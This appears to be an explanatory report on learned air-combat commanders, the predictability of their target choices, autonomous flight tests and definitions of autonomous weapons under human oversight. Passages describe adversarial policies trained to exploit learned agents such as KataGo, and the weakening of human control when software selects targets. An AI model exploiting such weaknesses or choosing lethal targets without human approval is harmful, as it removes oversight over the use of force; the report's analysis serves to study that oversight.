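Commanders can also differ a great deal even when they don't choose the target. In the Swiss group's three-dimensional study, where the commander never picks the opponent, Selmonaj and colleagues trained commanders with two similar learning algorithms, PPO and the newer SPO, which limit each policy update in different ways.

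| Team size | Algorithm | Fights won | Attack | Engage | Defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | SPO | 90% | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 against 3 | PPO | 88% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| 5 against 5 | SPO | 87% | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 5 against 5 | PPO | 82% | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| 10 against 10 | SPO | 83% | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| 10 against 10 | PPO | 80% | 61% | 33% | 6% |

In three-against-three fights, the 2-point difference in win rate is within the margin of error for 1,000 fights. Yet one system ordered attack 76 per cent of the time and the other 56 per cent. The PPO version spent much more time manoeuvring into position behind the enemy.

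The two versions also reacted differently to larger battles. All the commanders had trained at three against three. At ten against ten, the SPO version ordered fewer attacks and the PPO version ordered more. The changes were only 4 and 5 points, but someone who had seen how one version changed as teams grew would have expected the wrong change from the other.

A retrained commander could win as often as the old one and still behave differently enough to surprise the people who work with it. Testers would not see this change from win rates alone, so they would also need to compare the two commanders' orders in matched situations.

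Selmonaj and colleagues suggest that a detailed analysis could show which distances and angles lead the commander to choose each order, but they left it out of their study. That analysis would be much more useful for predicting behaviour than the published percentages, which are averages over the F-16s and A-4s. It would have to look at each aircraft type separately, because the two types have separate commanders.

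### When the aircraft does not do what the order suggests

Someone who correctly predicts the commander's order can still be wrong about how the aircraft will behave. In the two-dimensional study, aircraft using the fight policy fled in lopsided fights. Selmonaj and colleagues expect other unusual situations to reveal poor decisions too.

Target choice could make aircraft fail to carry out orders more often, because the fight policy never practised attacking the second-nearest opponent. The researchers did not count how often aircraft failed to carry out each kind of order, so we don't know whether it does.

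Friendly fire is another kind of surprise, and the researchers tried to reduce it by modifying the fight policy's reward. Under the modified reward, the aircraft that was shot down lost 2 points as well as the one that fired, which gave each aircraft a reason to stay out of its partner's line of fire. The researchers compared the original and modified rewards in 1,000 two-against-two fights without a commander.

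The extra penalty reduced friendly fire but made the aircraft more cautious. They shot down slightly fewer opponents, and noticeably more fights ended in draws. Selmonaj and colleagues kept the original reward because it gave better combat results, and concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve performance. A force that cared more about avoiding friendly fire could reasonably choose to keep the penalty.

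The researchers also tried to encourage teamwork by giving each aircraft half of its partner's reward on top of its own. This version performed worst. The more agile AC1 earned more reward than before, while the slower AC2 earned less, and they suspect that the AC2 had learned to let its partner do the work.

These tests involved only the fight policy. The study did not compare friendly fire under the two kinds of commander, so it does not show whether choosing targets makes such accidents more or less likely.

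### Can explanation methods help an observer?

Selmonaj and colleagues argue that the lack of explanations limits the use of learned policies in sensitive military settings. In their paper on explanation methods, they aim to connect the tactics the software finds with reasoning a person can follow. SUPSI, writing about an earlier presentation of this work, notes that interpretation is harder when one system manages a whole fleet.

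The two-level design by itself makes the aircraft's behaviour a little easier to predict, because people can read the orders. A screen can show that an aircraft is escaping or attacking a particular opponent, which is more informative than a stream of turns and speed changes. But the order doesn't show why the commander gave it or what would make the commander change it.

An analyst could find out by altering the input. In the example with Red 1 and Red 2, the analyst could move Red 1 closer in small steps and record when the order changes from "attack Red 2" to "escape". Repeating this for many positions would map the boundary between the two orders, which an observer could use to predict the commander's behaviour.

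Reward decomposition gives a different kind of explanation by splitting the expected reward into its parts. For the Swiss commander, the results for two orders might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Order | Kills | Aircraft lost | Boundary | Assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the second-nearest | +0.75 | −0.40 | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.43 |
| Escape | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.12 |

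An analyst could see that the attack offers a better chance of a kill but a higher risk of losing the aircraft. Showing this would require an additional network, because the critic in the Swiss system estimates the value of a situation rather than of each order. That network's estimates could also be wrong, or fail to match how the policy selects orders.

A third approach is to train a decision tree, a sequence of readable yes-or-no questions, to imitate the network. An air combat tree might first check whether any opponent is within 5 km, then whether that opponent is pointing at the aircraft. EASN's newsletter article *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization* reports that partners in a project to develop collaborative air combat systems presented a paper on extracting decision trees from neural policies at a 2026 conference, though that paper deals with path finding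 for several agents rather than combat.

The tree's accuracy also measures how predictable the commander is. If a short tree gives the same order as the network in 95 per cent of new situations, a person with the tree can foresee 95 per cent of the orders. Researchers could fit trees of the same size to a target-choice commander and an attack-or-flee commander and compare the trees' accuracy. This comparison would be a much better test than the entropy calculation because it takes the situation into account. But a tree large enough to copy the network almost perfectly might be too large for anyone to use.

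The fighter pilots who watched Dantas and colleagues' agents recognised tactics from their own training, but that does not show they could have predicted them, since people can recognise a manoeuvre they did not expect. A harder test would be to stop each recording just before a decision and ask the pilots what the agent will do next.

### Unfamiliar aircraft and opponents

A change in the layer below a policy can alter its results dramatically. Sun and Tan tested this in *BVR Sim* with a policy trained only on the F-16, which fought one against one against a fixed, rule-based opponent. A separate controller turned the policy's commands into control movements. The researchers put the same policy in five aircraft, first with a controller adjusted to each aircraft and then with the F-16's controller in all of them. Each win rate comes from 960 fights:

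| Aircraft | Controller adjusted to the aircraft | F-16 controller |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

Across the four new aircraft, the policy won 45.5 per cent of fights on average with adjusted controllers and 13.2 per cent without. Its best result with adjusted controllers was in the F-22, where it won no fights with the wrong controller. These figures come from an older experiment for which only summary results survive, so they can't show how much the outcome varies between training runs, though the gaps are very large. A Swiss commander also depends on its low-level policies to carry out its orders, so replacing them could change its results even if its own network stayed the same.

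Learned policies can cope with some new opponents. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fight in the video game *Horizon Forbidden West* against one enemy at a time from a set of 19. It won less often but remained competitive against enemies it had never met and against two of the toughest at once. Similarly, when Selmonaj and colleagues changed the number of opponents and their tactics, the best target-choice commander still won a fair share of its fights. They reported only the results of those fights, so it is unclear whether the commander won with its usual orders or by behaving quite differently.

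Many air combat tests show little about stability because the opponents are too familiar. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), for example, the opponents stay fixed during both training and evaluation. Pierron and Lahire note that many studies also use identical aircraft on both sides, simplify the sensors, and assume perfect or nearly perfect communication within the team. A policy that looks dependable in those conditions may behave differently when a radar track is wrong or a radio link fails.

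More varied training is the obvious remedy. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) trains a team for long-range combat against a pool of opponents that starts with a rule-based expert program and gains learned policies during training. The Swiss commander, by contrast, trained against a fixed mix of opponents. Dantas and colleagues plan to train future agents by self-play against adaptive opponents.

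### Opponents trained to find a weakness

An enemy would look for situations that the designers had missed. The clearest evidence that this can work comes from the board game Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recounts how researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of the games by luring KataGo into serious mistakes, although amateurs could easily defeat it.

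The original form of this attack, introduced by Gleave and colleagues, requires no access to the victim's observations, actions or rewards, according to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The attacking policy learns to behave in ways that provoke the victim into odd decisions. In the paper's own experiments, making one member of a cooperative team act at random could greatly increase the team's failure rate. This suggests that one damaged or malfunctioning aircraft could disrupt the rest of its flight.

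A learned policy can fail in quite ordinary situations. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) examined agents in *Overcooked*, a game in which players share a small kitchen. One agent had learned to expect its partner to move around it clockwise. When the partner went counterclockwise, which was just as sensible, they got stuck, each waiting for the other to move. The game is cooperative, but the failure came from a habit the agent learned in training, and a learned air combat policy could have such habits too.

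An enemy could find a weakness in the nearest-opponent rule without any training. A fast red aircraft could fly close to the blue team and then fly away, drawing every attacking blue aircraft after it while the other red aircraft moved into position. An attack-or-flee commander could respond only by ordering escape. A target-choice commander could send its aircraft after another opponent, although it might have weaknesses that are less obvious.

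Being predictable to a supervisor can therefore mean being predictable to the enemy. The supervisor can have an advantage if the system displays its orders on a protected screen, because the enemy has to infer them from the aircraft's movements. Designers know what the enemy can exploit in a fixed rule and can test their defences against it, but with a learned choice they have to find the weakness before they can do the same. In the Swiss simulator, designers could train one enemy commander to beat the target-choice commander and another to beat the attack-or-flee commander, then compare how far the win rates of the two original commanders fell.

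## What do combat aircraft programmes now leave to software?

Software has flown real fighters through dogfights, intercepts and missile evasion, and has flown two uncrewed jets together to practise long-range tactics. In the American tests, people set the tasks, and the US Air Force says it retains human oversight of weapon release. There is no clear public evidence that a real aircraft has used a learned policy to choose among several opponents.

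The best-documented tests, like the AlphaDogfight Trials, had a single opponent, so there was no target to choose. A test flight is therefore useful evidence about target selection only if it had at least two opponents and it is clear who or what chose between them.

### The X-62A: dogfights, then infrared intercepts

The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses the X-62A, a modified F-16, to test experimental flight software. In September 2023, an AI agent flew it against a crewed F-16 as part of Air Combat Evolution, the DARPA programme that took AI dogfighting from the simulator into the air. According to the 310th Space Wing, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that in 2023 the X-62A had broken one of the most significant barriers in combat aviation.

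The software did the manoeuvring in simulated combat, with help that an enemy would not provide. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* reports that the Air Force later disclosed that the two jets had exchanged data directly the whole time. The X-62A therefore probably did not need its own sensors to find the F-16. The AlphaDogfight simulator similarly gave each agent its opponent's exact position.

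In April 2026, the Air Force tested an AI agent with a real sensor in a series of tests called HAVE HEAT. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which finds other aircraft by their heat, and the agent used the pod's live data to intercept a T-38 jet trainer. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

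TWZ reports that the aircraft's AI spotted, tracked and intercepted the T-38. In *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, Ryan (2026) says instead that the pod tracked the T-38 and supplied the data, while the agent flew the aircraft. The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, fits Ryan's version better because it describes agents that take in sensor data and direct the aircraft. The test planners had chosen the T-38 in advance, and none of these accounts mentions a real or simulated shot.

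The sample is also small. The accounts don't give the number of attempts, and even 27 successes in 27 attempts would be consistent with a failure rate of about 10 per cent.

A second aircraft in view would have made the task harder by complicating target selection. A passive infrared sensor measures the direction to another aircraft but not, by itself, the distance. The nearest-opponent rule is simple, but it depends on distance, so an aircraft with only this kind of sensor could go after the wrong opponent. The X-62A's next upgrade includes a radar, which does measure distance.

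The Test Pilot School ran HAVE HOLIDAYS alongside HAVE HEAT. It tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Kohler does not specify the limits. If they covered which aircraft the software may attack, a person could narrow a learned commander's choice of targets without choosing each one.

On 23 February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that the X-62A had also flown missile-evasion manoeuvres under the control of one of its AI agents, as reported in Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*. Together, these tests cover much the same skills as the fight and escape policies in the Swiss study, but the accounts describe each skill being tested separately, with no commander switching between them.

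### The VENOM F-16s and the move to longer range

There is only one X-62A. The Air Force and DARPA's VENOM programme has fitted standard F-16s with equipment that lets an AI agent control the flight and sensors, so that more software can be tested in more aircraft. TWZ reports that there are six such aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July 2026 that one of them was flying under an agent's control. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can take back control with a switch.

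DARPA describes this as testing with a human on the loop. But the switch determines who flies the aircraft, which is a different kind of control from a veto over targets. A pilot in the cockpit will notice a dangerous turn immediately but may not know which of several distant aircraft the agent is turning towards. DARPA's announcement mentions no opponent or weapon, so manoeuvring is the only step of an attack that these flights clearly tested.

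DARPA will next use the VENOM aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which covers multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI dogfights within visual range as routine and longer range as the next step. Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, the incoming programme manager, said in the July announcement that DARPA now had the opportunity to create "dominant autonomy" for this kind of fight.

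Highland's predecessor, Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, was more cautious. He said AI could help people manage the complexity of long-range combat, but that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it. DARPA expects the tests to lead to human pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft, but it did not say whether those pilots would name each target or give the team a broader task and let software pick the targets.

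### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly with its crewed fighters. The first two types are Anduril's FQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' FQ-42A Dark Merlin. TWZ reports that the Air Force hopes to begin fielding them by 2030.

The Air Force buys the tactical software separately from the aircraft. Bradley (2026), in *Beyond the Airframe*, describes this split from the viewpoint of Shield AI, one of the software companies. Platform autonomy keeps the jet stable and airworthy, while mission autonomy makes tactical decisions. This resembles the split between low-level policies and a commander, although mission autonomy may include much of the flying that the Swiss researchers assign to low-level policies.

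In June 2026, the Air Force set up a competitive market for mission software with six vendors, according to Air Force Materiel Command. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) describes a test in which one YFQ-44A switched between the two companies' programs during a single flight. The same aircraft could therefore be on different rungs of the ladder depending on which vendor's software it is running.

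Operators give these aircraft commands instead of steering them. Jason Levin, a senior vice president at Anduril, said in October 2025 that no operator was flying the YFQ-44A with a stick and throttle, according to Air Force Times. Military Times (2026) reports that a YFQ-42A carried out commands from a ground operator for more than four hours. In April 2026, airmen from the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, controlled a YFQ-44A in an exercise, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*.

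Software can fly an aircraft without choosing its target. An operator could name the target aircraft and let the software fly the whole attack. This arrangement is the lowest rung of the ladder.

#### A real missile at a digital target

In July 2026, Air Force Materiel Command announced that a YFQ-44A had fired a real AIM-120, a radar-guided missile for use beyond visual range, at a digital target that existed only as data. The test is much better evidence that the aircraft can release a missile than that it can find and identify an enemy. It is unclear who or what designated the target, but there was only one, so there was little choice to make.

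#### Directions from an F-22

Crewed fighters began flying alongside the CCA in the summer of 2026, but at first they did not control the drones. One exercise, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, paired a YFQ-44A with crewed fighters that the Air Force did not identify, according to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026). A fighter first controlled one of the drones in early October, according to D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026). An F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A "high-level tactical directives", and the drone's software carried them out through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

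How much the pilot delegated depends on what the directives were. "Attack that aircraft" would leave the choice of target to the pilot, while "Keep enemies out of this area" would leave it to the software as soon as more than one enemy appeared. The Air Force's description fits both, and it is unclear which kind the pilot gave.

The same question applies to earlier tests with an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger. In June 2025, an MQ-20 flown by Shield AI's Hivemind software achieved its first simulated air-to-air kill, according to The Aviationist. F-22 pilots controlled an MQ-20 in November 2025 and February 2026. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes the pilot using a tablet to control the drone.

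Lockheed Martin has demonstrated a similar interface, a touchscreen that it says lets the pilot of an F-22 or F-35 direct several drones to engage enemies (*Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance*). Such a screen could let the pilot select a particular enemy, or only order the drones to attack.

#### Two aircraft together

On 26 October 2026, Hivemind flew two FQ-44As in formation over the Nevada Test and Training Range. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that the two aircraft carried out coordinated manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes the flight as the first formation flight of its kind for the CCA.

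According to an AI-generated summary above the Greek article, an operator on the ground gave general instructions and did not need to guide the aircraft continuously. This is plausible because operators had controlled single aircraft in the same way, but such a summary is weak evidence for the exact division of work.

Two aircraft can coordinate to hold formation, spread out and turn away from a threat without selecting targets or dividing opponents between them. It is unclear how many opponents, if any, the October scenario included, or whether the software assigned them to particular aircraft.

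Four CCA are taking part in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*. The question of who assigns targets is harder to avoid with four aircraft, because an operator who names a target for each one must make four decisions and keep them up to date.

### Two drones against two simulated adversaries

The US Navy has come closer than the other programmes to a public test of target selection. On 11 December 2025, it flew two BQM-177As, small jets normally used as practice targets, off the coast of California. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) reports that Hivemind flew both aircraft in a scenario that also included a virtual F/A-18 fighter and two simulated adversaries.

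The F/A-18 acted as mission lead and directed the drones to defend certain patrol positions. When the adversaries tried to enter those areas, the drones responded "according to their mission tasking". In Shield AI (2026), the company's account of the same test, the adversaries are "constructive" aircraft, which in military simulation usually means that a computer controls them. "Virtual" usually means that a real person operates a simulated aircraft, so a person was probably giving the F/A-18's orders.

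An order to defend a place differs from an order to attack an aircraft. The person decides where the drones should fight, but someone or something else still has to decide which drone goes after which intruder. Several arrangements would fit the Navy's description:

- Each drone guarded its own position and responded to any adversary that entered it.
- A written rule or a solver divided the adversaries between the drones.
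- A learned policy chose a target for each drone.
- The F/A-18 assigned the adversaries, and the public accounts left this out.

The first two are close to the ladder's third rung, because a fixed procedure supplies the target. A learned choice would be on the fourth, and assignment by the F/A-18 would be on the first. Shield AI calls the drones' behaviour "coordinated", which suggests that they did not choose independently. If each had picked one of the two adversaries at random, both would have gone after the same one half the time. But a simple rule that gives each drone its own area would also coordinate them, without any learning.

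The public accounts don't make clear which of these the Navy used. In the test, software flew real aircraft and responded to more than one simulated adversary, but neither account describes a shot.

### Gripen E and a British aircraft

Sweden has the clearest public example of a learned agent on an operational fighter. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported in November 2026 that Saab had flown its own AI agents on the Gripen E, and that an agent controlled the aircraft autonomously in beyond-visual-range combat scenarios. Saab trains the agents for millions of flight hours in simulation, where they learn by having their actions continuously evaluated against set objectives. This is essentially reinforcement learning, although Saab says its family of agents uses various AI techniques.

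These agents are intended for "tactical decision-making", which could easily include target selection. The report does not mention how many opponents there were, who designated them or whether the agent could fire, even in simulation. The description would fit both an agent that only set the aircraft's course against one known opponent and an agent that chose among four.

Saab intends the agents either to support a pilot in the cockpit or to fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed ones, so the same agent could operate at different levels of autonomy.

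Britain is at an earlier stage. BAE Systems has paid for the development of Brontanax, an autonomous aircraft that is meant to give the Royal Air Force its first operational experience with this class of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Brontanax Is Leading UK RAF Toward Autonomous Air Combat*. The capability has not been demonstrated, and it is unclear what the software will decide.

### Who decides to fire

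The most direct official statement came in Air Force Materiel Command's announcement of 15 July 2026, which accompanied that month's missile test. It emphasised "the retention of human oversight for weapon release" but did not attribute the statement to a named official. "Oversight" could mean that a human approved the shot (in the loop) or only that a human could have stopped it (on the loop).

TWZ wrote in August 2026, without naming an official, that the Air Force expects people to be at least on the loop for the foreseeable future, especially to authorise lethal attacks. TWZ expects the arrangements to change as the software improves and operators come to trust it. Shield AI (2026) said in June that under its production contract it would develop software for several autonomous aircraft that work together "under human supervision", but it did not say what the supervisor must approve.

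These statements are compatible with a system in which a person authorises every shot but software chooses every target. The aircraft could select an opponent, fly towards it for a minute and request permission only when ready to fire. The person could refuse, but by then another target might be out of reach. The person would be in the loop for firing and, at most, on the loop for target selection. The ladder's second rung is stricter because it requires the person to approve the target before the attack begins.

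The difference matters in practice when an aircraft loses its radio link. Bradley writes that Hivemind can carry out a commander's intent in places where the datalink "goes dark". An aircraft without a link cannot fire if a person must approve each shot at the time. To fire, it would need a person to have authorised the attack in advance, either against a particular aircraft or against any enemy that meets certain conditions. The second kind of authorisation would let the software choose the target. Neither the Air Force statements nor Bradley's account explains which arrangement the CCA will use.

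### Where the flights stand on the ladder

The table places the main flights on the ladder of delegation as far as public accounts allow. "Unclear" means the evidence fits more than one rung.

| Flight | Opponents | Who set the target or task | Weapon | Closest rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfight, 2023 | One crewed F-16 | Test planners | Simulated combat | 1 |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | One T-38 | Test planners | None mentioned | 1 |
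| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | None mentioned | Test planners | None mentioned | Not an attack |
| Navy BQM-177As, December 2025 | Two simulated aircraft | Virtual F/A-18 ordered them to defend positions | None mentioned | Unclear: 1, 3 or 4 |
| YFQ-44A missile test, July 2026 | One digital target | Unclear | Real AIM-120, human oversight | Unclear: 1 or 2 |
| YFQ-44A with F-22, October 2026 | Unclear | F-22 pilot gave directives | Simulated combat tasks | Unclear |
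| Two FQ-44As, October 2026 | Unclear | Probably a ground operator | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gripen E, reported November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | None mentioned | Unclear |

The clearest cases are all on the lowest rung, and they are clear mainly because there was only one opponent. Tests have since moved towards longer ranges and more aircraft, where software has more to decide, but public descriptions are no more specific about target selection. They include the number of intercepts the X-62A flew, for example, but not whether the F-22 pilot named a target.

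A flown system would match the Swiss target-choice commander only if it faced several opponents, its software chose among them, and a learned policy made that choice. The Navy test had several opponents, and Saab has flown agents trained in simulation, but neither is publicly known to have met all three conditions.

Secrecy limits what we can conclude from the lack of evidence. According to TWZ, Ron Fehlen of Lockheed Martin said publicly that the X-62A's agents had used classified infrared data, so a more sensitive test of target selection could well have taken place without an announcement. China and Turkey are also developing uncrewed combat aircraft, and the American, Swedish and British flights don't show what Chinese or Turkish software is allowed to choose.

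## Is a human still choosing the target if the commander may only attack or flee?

No, a human is not choosing the target unless someone has selected it separately. When the commander may only attack or flee, a fixed rule in the same machine selects the nearest opponent, replacing the learned selection. Whether a human has selected the target depends on what someone approved before the attack, which could be one aircraft, a group of aircraft, or anything hostile in an area.

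### The rule makes the selection

In the Swiss two-dimensional system, an attack-or-flee commander orders an attack without naming an opponent. A few lines of ordinary code then select the closest opponent without human involvement, and the program directs the fight policy at it. With a target-choice commander, a neural network selects the opponent instead.

The programmer who wrote the rule chose a criterion without knowing which aircraft would meet it, which is different from choosing the target. If setting a criterion in advance counted as choosing the target, the designers of a target-choice commander would also be choosing all its targets, because they wrote the reward it learned from, and no machine would ever choose a target.

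The pilot who starts the attack has a better claim to be choosing the target. A pilot who knows the rule and can see the positions knows which opponent the rule would pick at that moment, and might start the attack for that reason. But the positions change. Suppose Red 1 is 20 km away, Red 2 is 26 km away, and Red 2 is approaching 600 knots faster than Red 1. After about 19 seconds Red 2 becomes the nearest, and the aircraft switches to an opponent the pilot may never have considered.

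The learned policy also keeps some influence over the target. An attack-or-flee commander can order escape while Red 1 is the nearest opponent and attack once Red 2 is nearest, effectively vetoing the rule's choice. Selmonaj and colleagues did not test whether their commanders learned to do this. The low-level policies can also fire under an escape order, so an aircraft might shoot down an opponent that neither the commander nor the rule had picked.

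Still, the attack-or-flee design makes it easy to add a human choice. Its orders don't name a target, so a pilot could choose one. The program would give the fight policy the data for the aircraft the pilot chose, and the commander would decide only when to attack and when to flee. The pilot's choice would have to replace the nearest-opponent rule, which would otherwise switch targets whenever another opponent came closer.

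### One opponent, a group or an area

Three cases cover most of what a pilot could approve:

- **One opponent.** The pilot names an aircraft, and the software attacks only that one.
- **A group.** The pilot approves an attack on, say, a flight of four enemy fighters, and the software decides which of its own aircraft attacks which.
- **An area.** The pilot lets the software attack any hostile aircraft it finds in a certain block of airspace.

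For a group or an area, either a fixed rule or a learned commander could make the remaining choices.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". These definitions don't depend on how the software selects targets, so using a nearest-opponent rule counts as selection just as much as using a neural network.

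A system that attacks one named opponent is semi-autonomous. The software may track the target, time the shot and guide the weapon, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

The directive gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a specific target group, and it allows the software to prioritise targets that the operator has selected. A pilot could therefore approve an attack on a flight of four and let a target-choice commander divide them up, and the system would still be semi-autonomous. But a pilot who approved attacks on every aircraft of a certain model would not have selected a specific group.

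If the pilot only authorizes attacks within an area, the system is autonomous, even if it follows a rule to attack the nearest opponent and the pilot can stop it at any time.

The Pentagon's categories therefore don't correspond to how much choice is delegated to the commander. A commander choosing among the aircraft in a flight the pilot has approved is semi-autonomous, while an attack-or-flee commander released into an area is autonomous, although it has less freedom to choose. The classification depends much more on what the pilot approved than on whether the selector is learned.

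### Keeping to the approved group

Without changes to the program, neither of the Swiss commanders would keep to an approved group, because the program treats every opponent in the fight as a possible target. If a fifth enemy came closest, the nearest-opponent rule would send an aircraft after it. The program would need to remove unapproved aircraft from the list of possible targets and check what is in front of the cannon before each shot.

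A group of targets can also break up before the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one at a time, or who would be responsible if the drones attacked unlawfully.

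Aircraft scatter much faster than tanks. Two fighters flying in opposite directions at 500 knots are 31 km apart after a minute. If the radar tracks each one without a break, the pilot's approval can continue to apply to it. If the radar loses a fighter and later finds an aircraft nearby, the software has to determine whether it is the same one, and a false match would put an unapproved aircraft on the target list.

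How much the software chooses also depends on how many of the group the pilot wants destroyed. If the pilot wants all four destroyed, the software decides only the order and which attacker takes which target. If the pilot asks for any two, the software also picks one of six possible pairs of targets. The directive treats both cases as semi-autonomous, but the second leaves much more of the choice to the software. Even when the order is to destroy all four, the software can end up choosing which ones are destroyed if the attackers run out of ammunition halfway.

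### What the Pentagon requires of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the review.

Some autonomous weapons don't need the senior review either. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that select and attack equipment to defend drones on operational deployment. An enemy fighter probably counts as equipment even with a pilot inside. A supervised drone might therefore be exempt when it chooses targets to protect other drones. The same drone would need the review before going out to clear an area of enemy fighters, though the two missions could look much alike in a real fight.

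A fixed rule should pass the review more easily than a learned one. The reviewers must check that the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. The directive also calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, and for tests that look for unexpected behaviour. A rule that compares distances is much easier to audit and explain than a network that weighs 34 numbers. Replacing the fixed rule in an approved weapon with a learned selector could also be a large enough change to require a new review.

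Every system, autonomous or not, must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define this phrase. According to Just Security, the United States said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though it is often misread that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". The revision did not add an approval requirement. A Pentagon official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

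Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the reviews to be transparent and the waivers rare. It notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. It also calls for national laws and a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so, and the definitions here come from the January 2023 version.

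Congress may also write some of the policy into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require autonomous weapons to let operators intervene and to keep records of "target selection data and logic". A list of distances would be a complete record for a nearest-opponent rule, but even if the system saved every input and output of a target-choice commander, these would not explain why the network selected one opponent over another.

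### The Red Cross and United Nations definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, defined autonomous weapons in its 2021 position as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on, and it strikes when its sensors find something that matches a general description, or "target profile". The person does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

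"The nearest aircraft labelled hostile" is a target profile in this sense, so an attack-or-flee commander in an open area is also an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition. But that definition has no separate category for a group of targets that a person has approved. A pilot who wants all four aircraft in a flight destroyed has arguably chosen each target, but if the software decides which two of them to attack, it has made at least part of the selection.

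The United Nations has described autonomous weapons in more than one way. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites UN guidance that describes them as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A broader 2025 draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons covers weapons that can identify a target, select it, or both, and then engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks.

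The difference would matter in air combat if a pilot marked each aircraft on the radar as hostile or not, and the software then picked its targets from the hostile ones. A literal reading of the UN guidance would exclude this system because the pilot identifies the aircraft, but the expert group's draft would include it because the software still selects and engages targets. The Swiss commanders work in much the same way, except that the simulator labels the aircraft.

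The three cases come out as follows:

| What the pilot approves | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross | UN expert group's 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named opponent | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| A flight that the software divides up | Semi-autonomous | Unclear | Unclear |
| Any hostile aircraft in an area | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

These answers assume that the software keeps to what the pilot approved. They are the same for a fixed rule and a learned commander.

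### Would a ban on unpredictable weapons cover a learned selector?

The Red Cross wants to ban only some of the weapons that meet its definition of an autonomous weapon, namely those that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow the others within limits on the kind of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use, provided a person could step in. An air combat system that could attack only enemy military aircraft, in a small area and for a short time, could probably meet those conditions.

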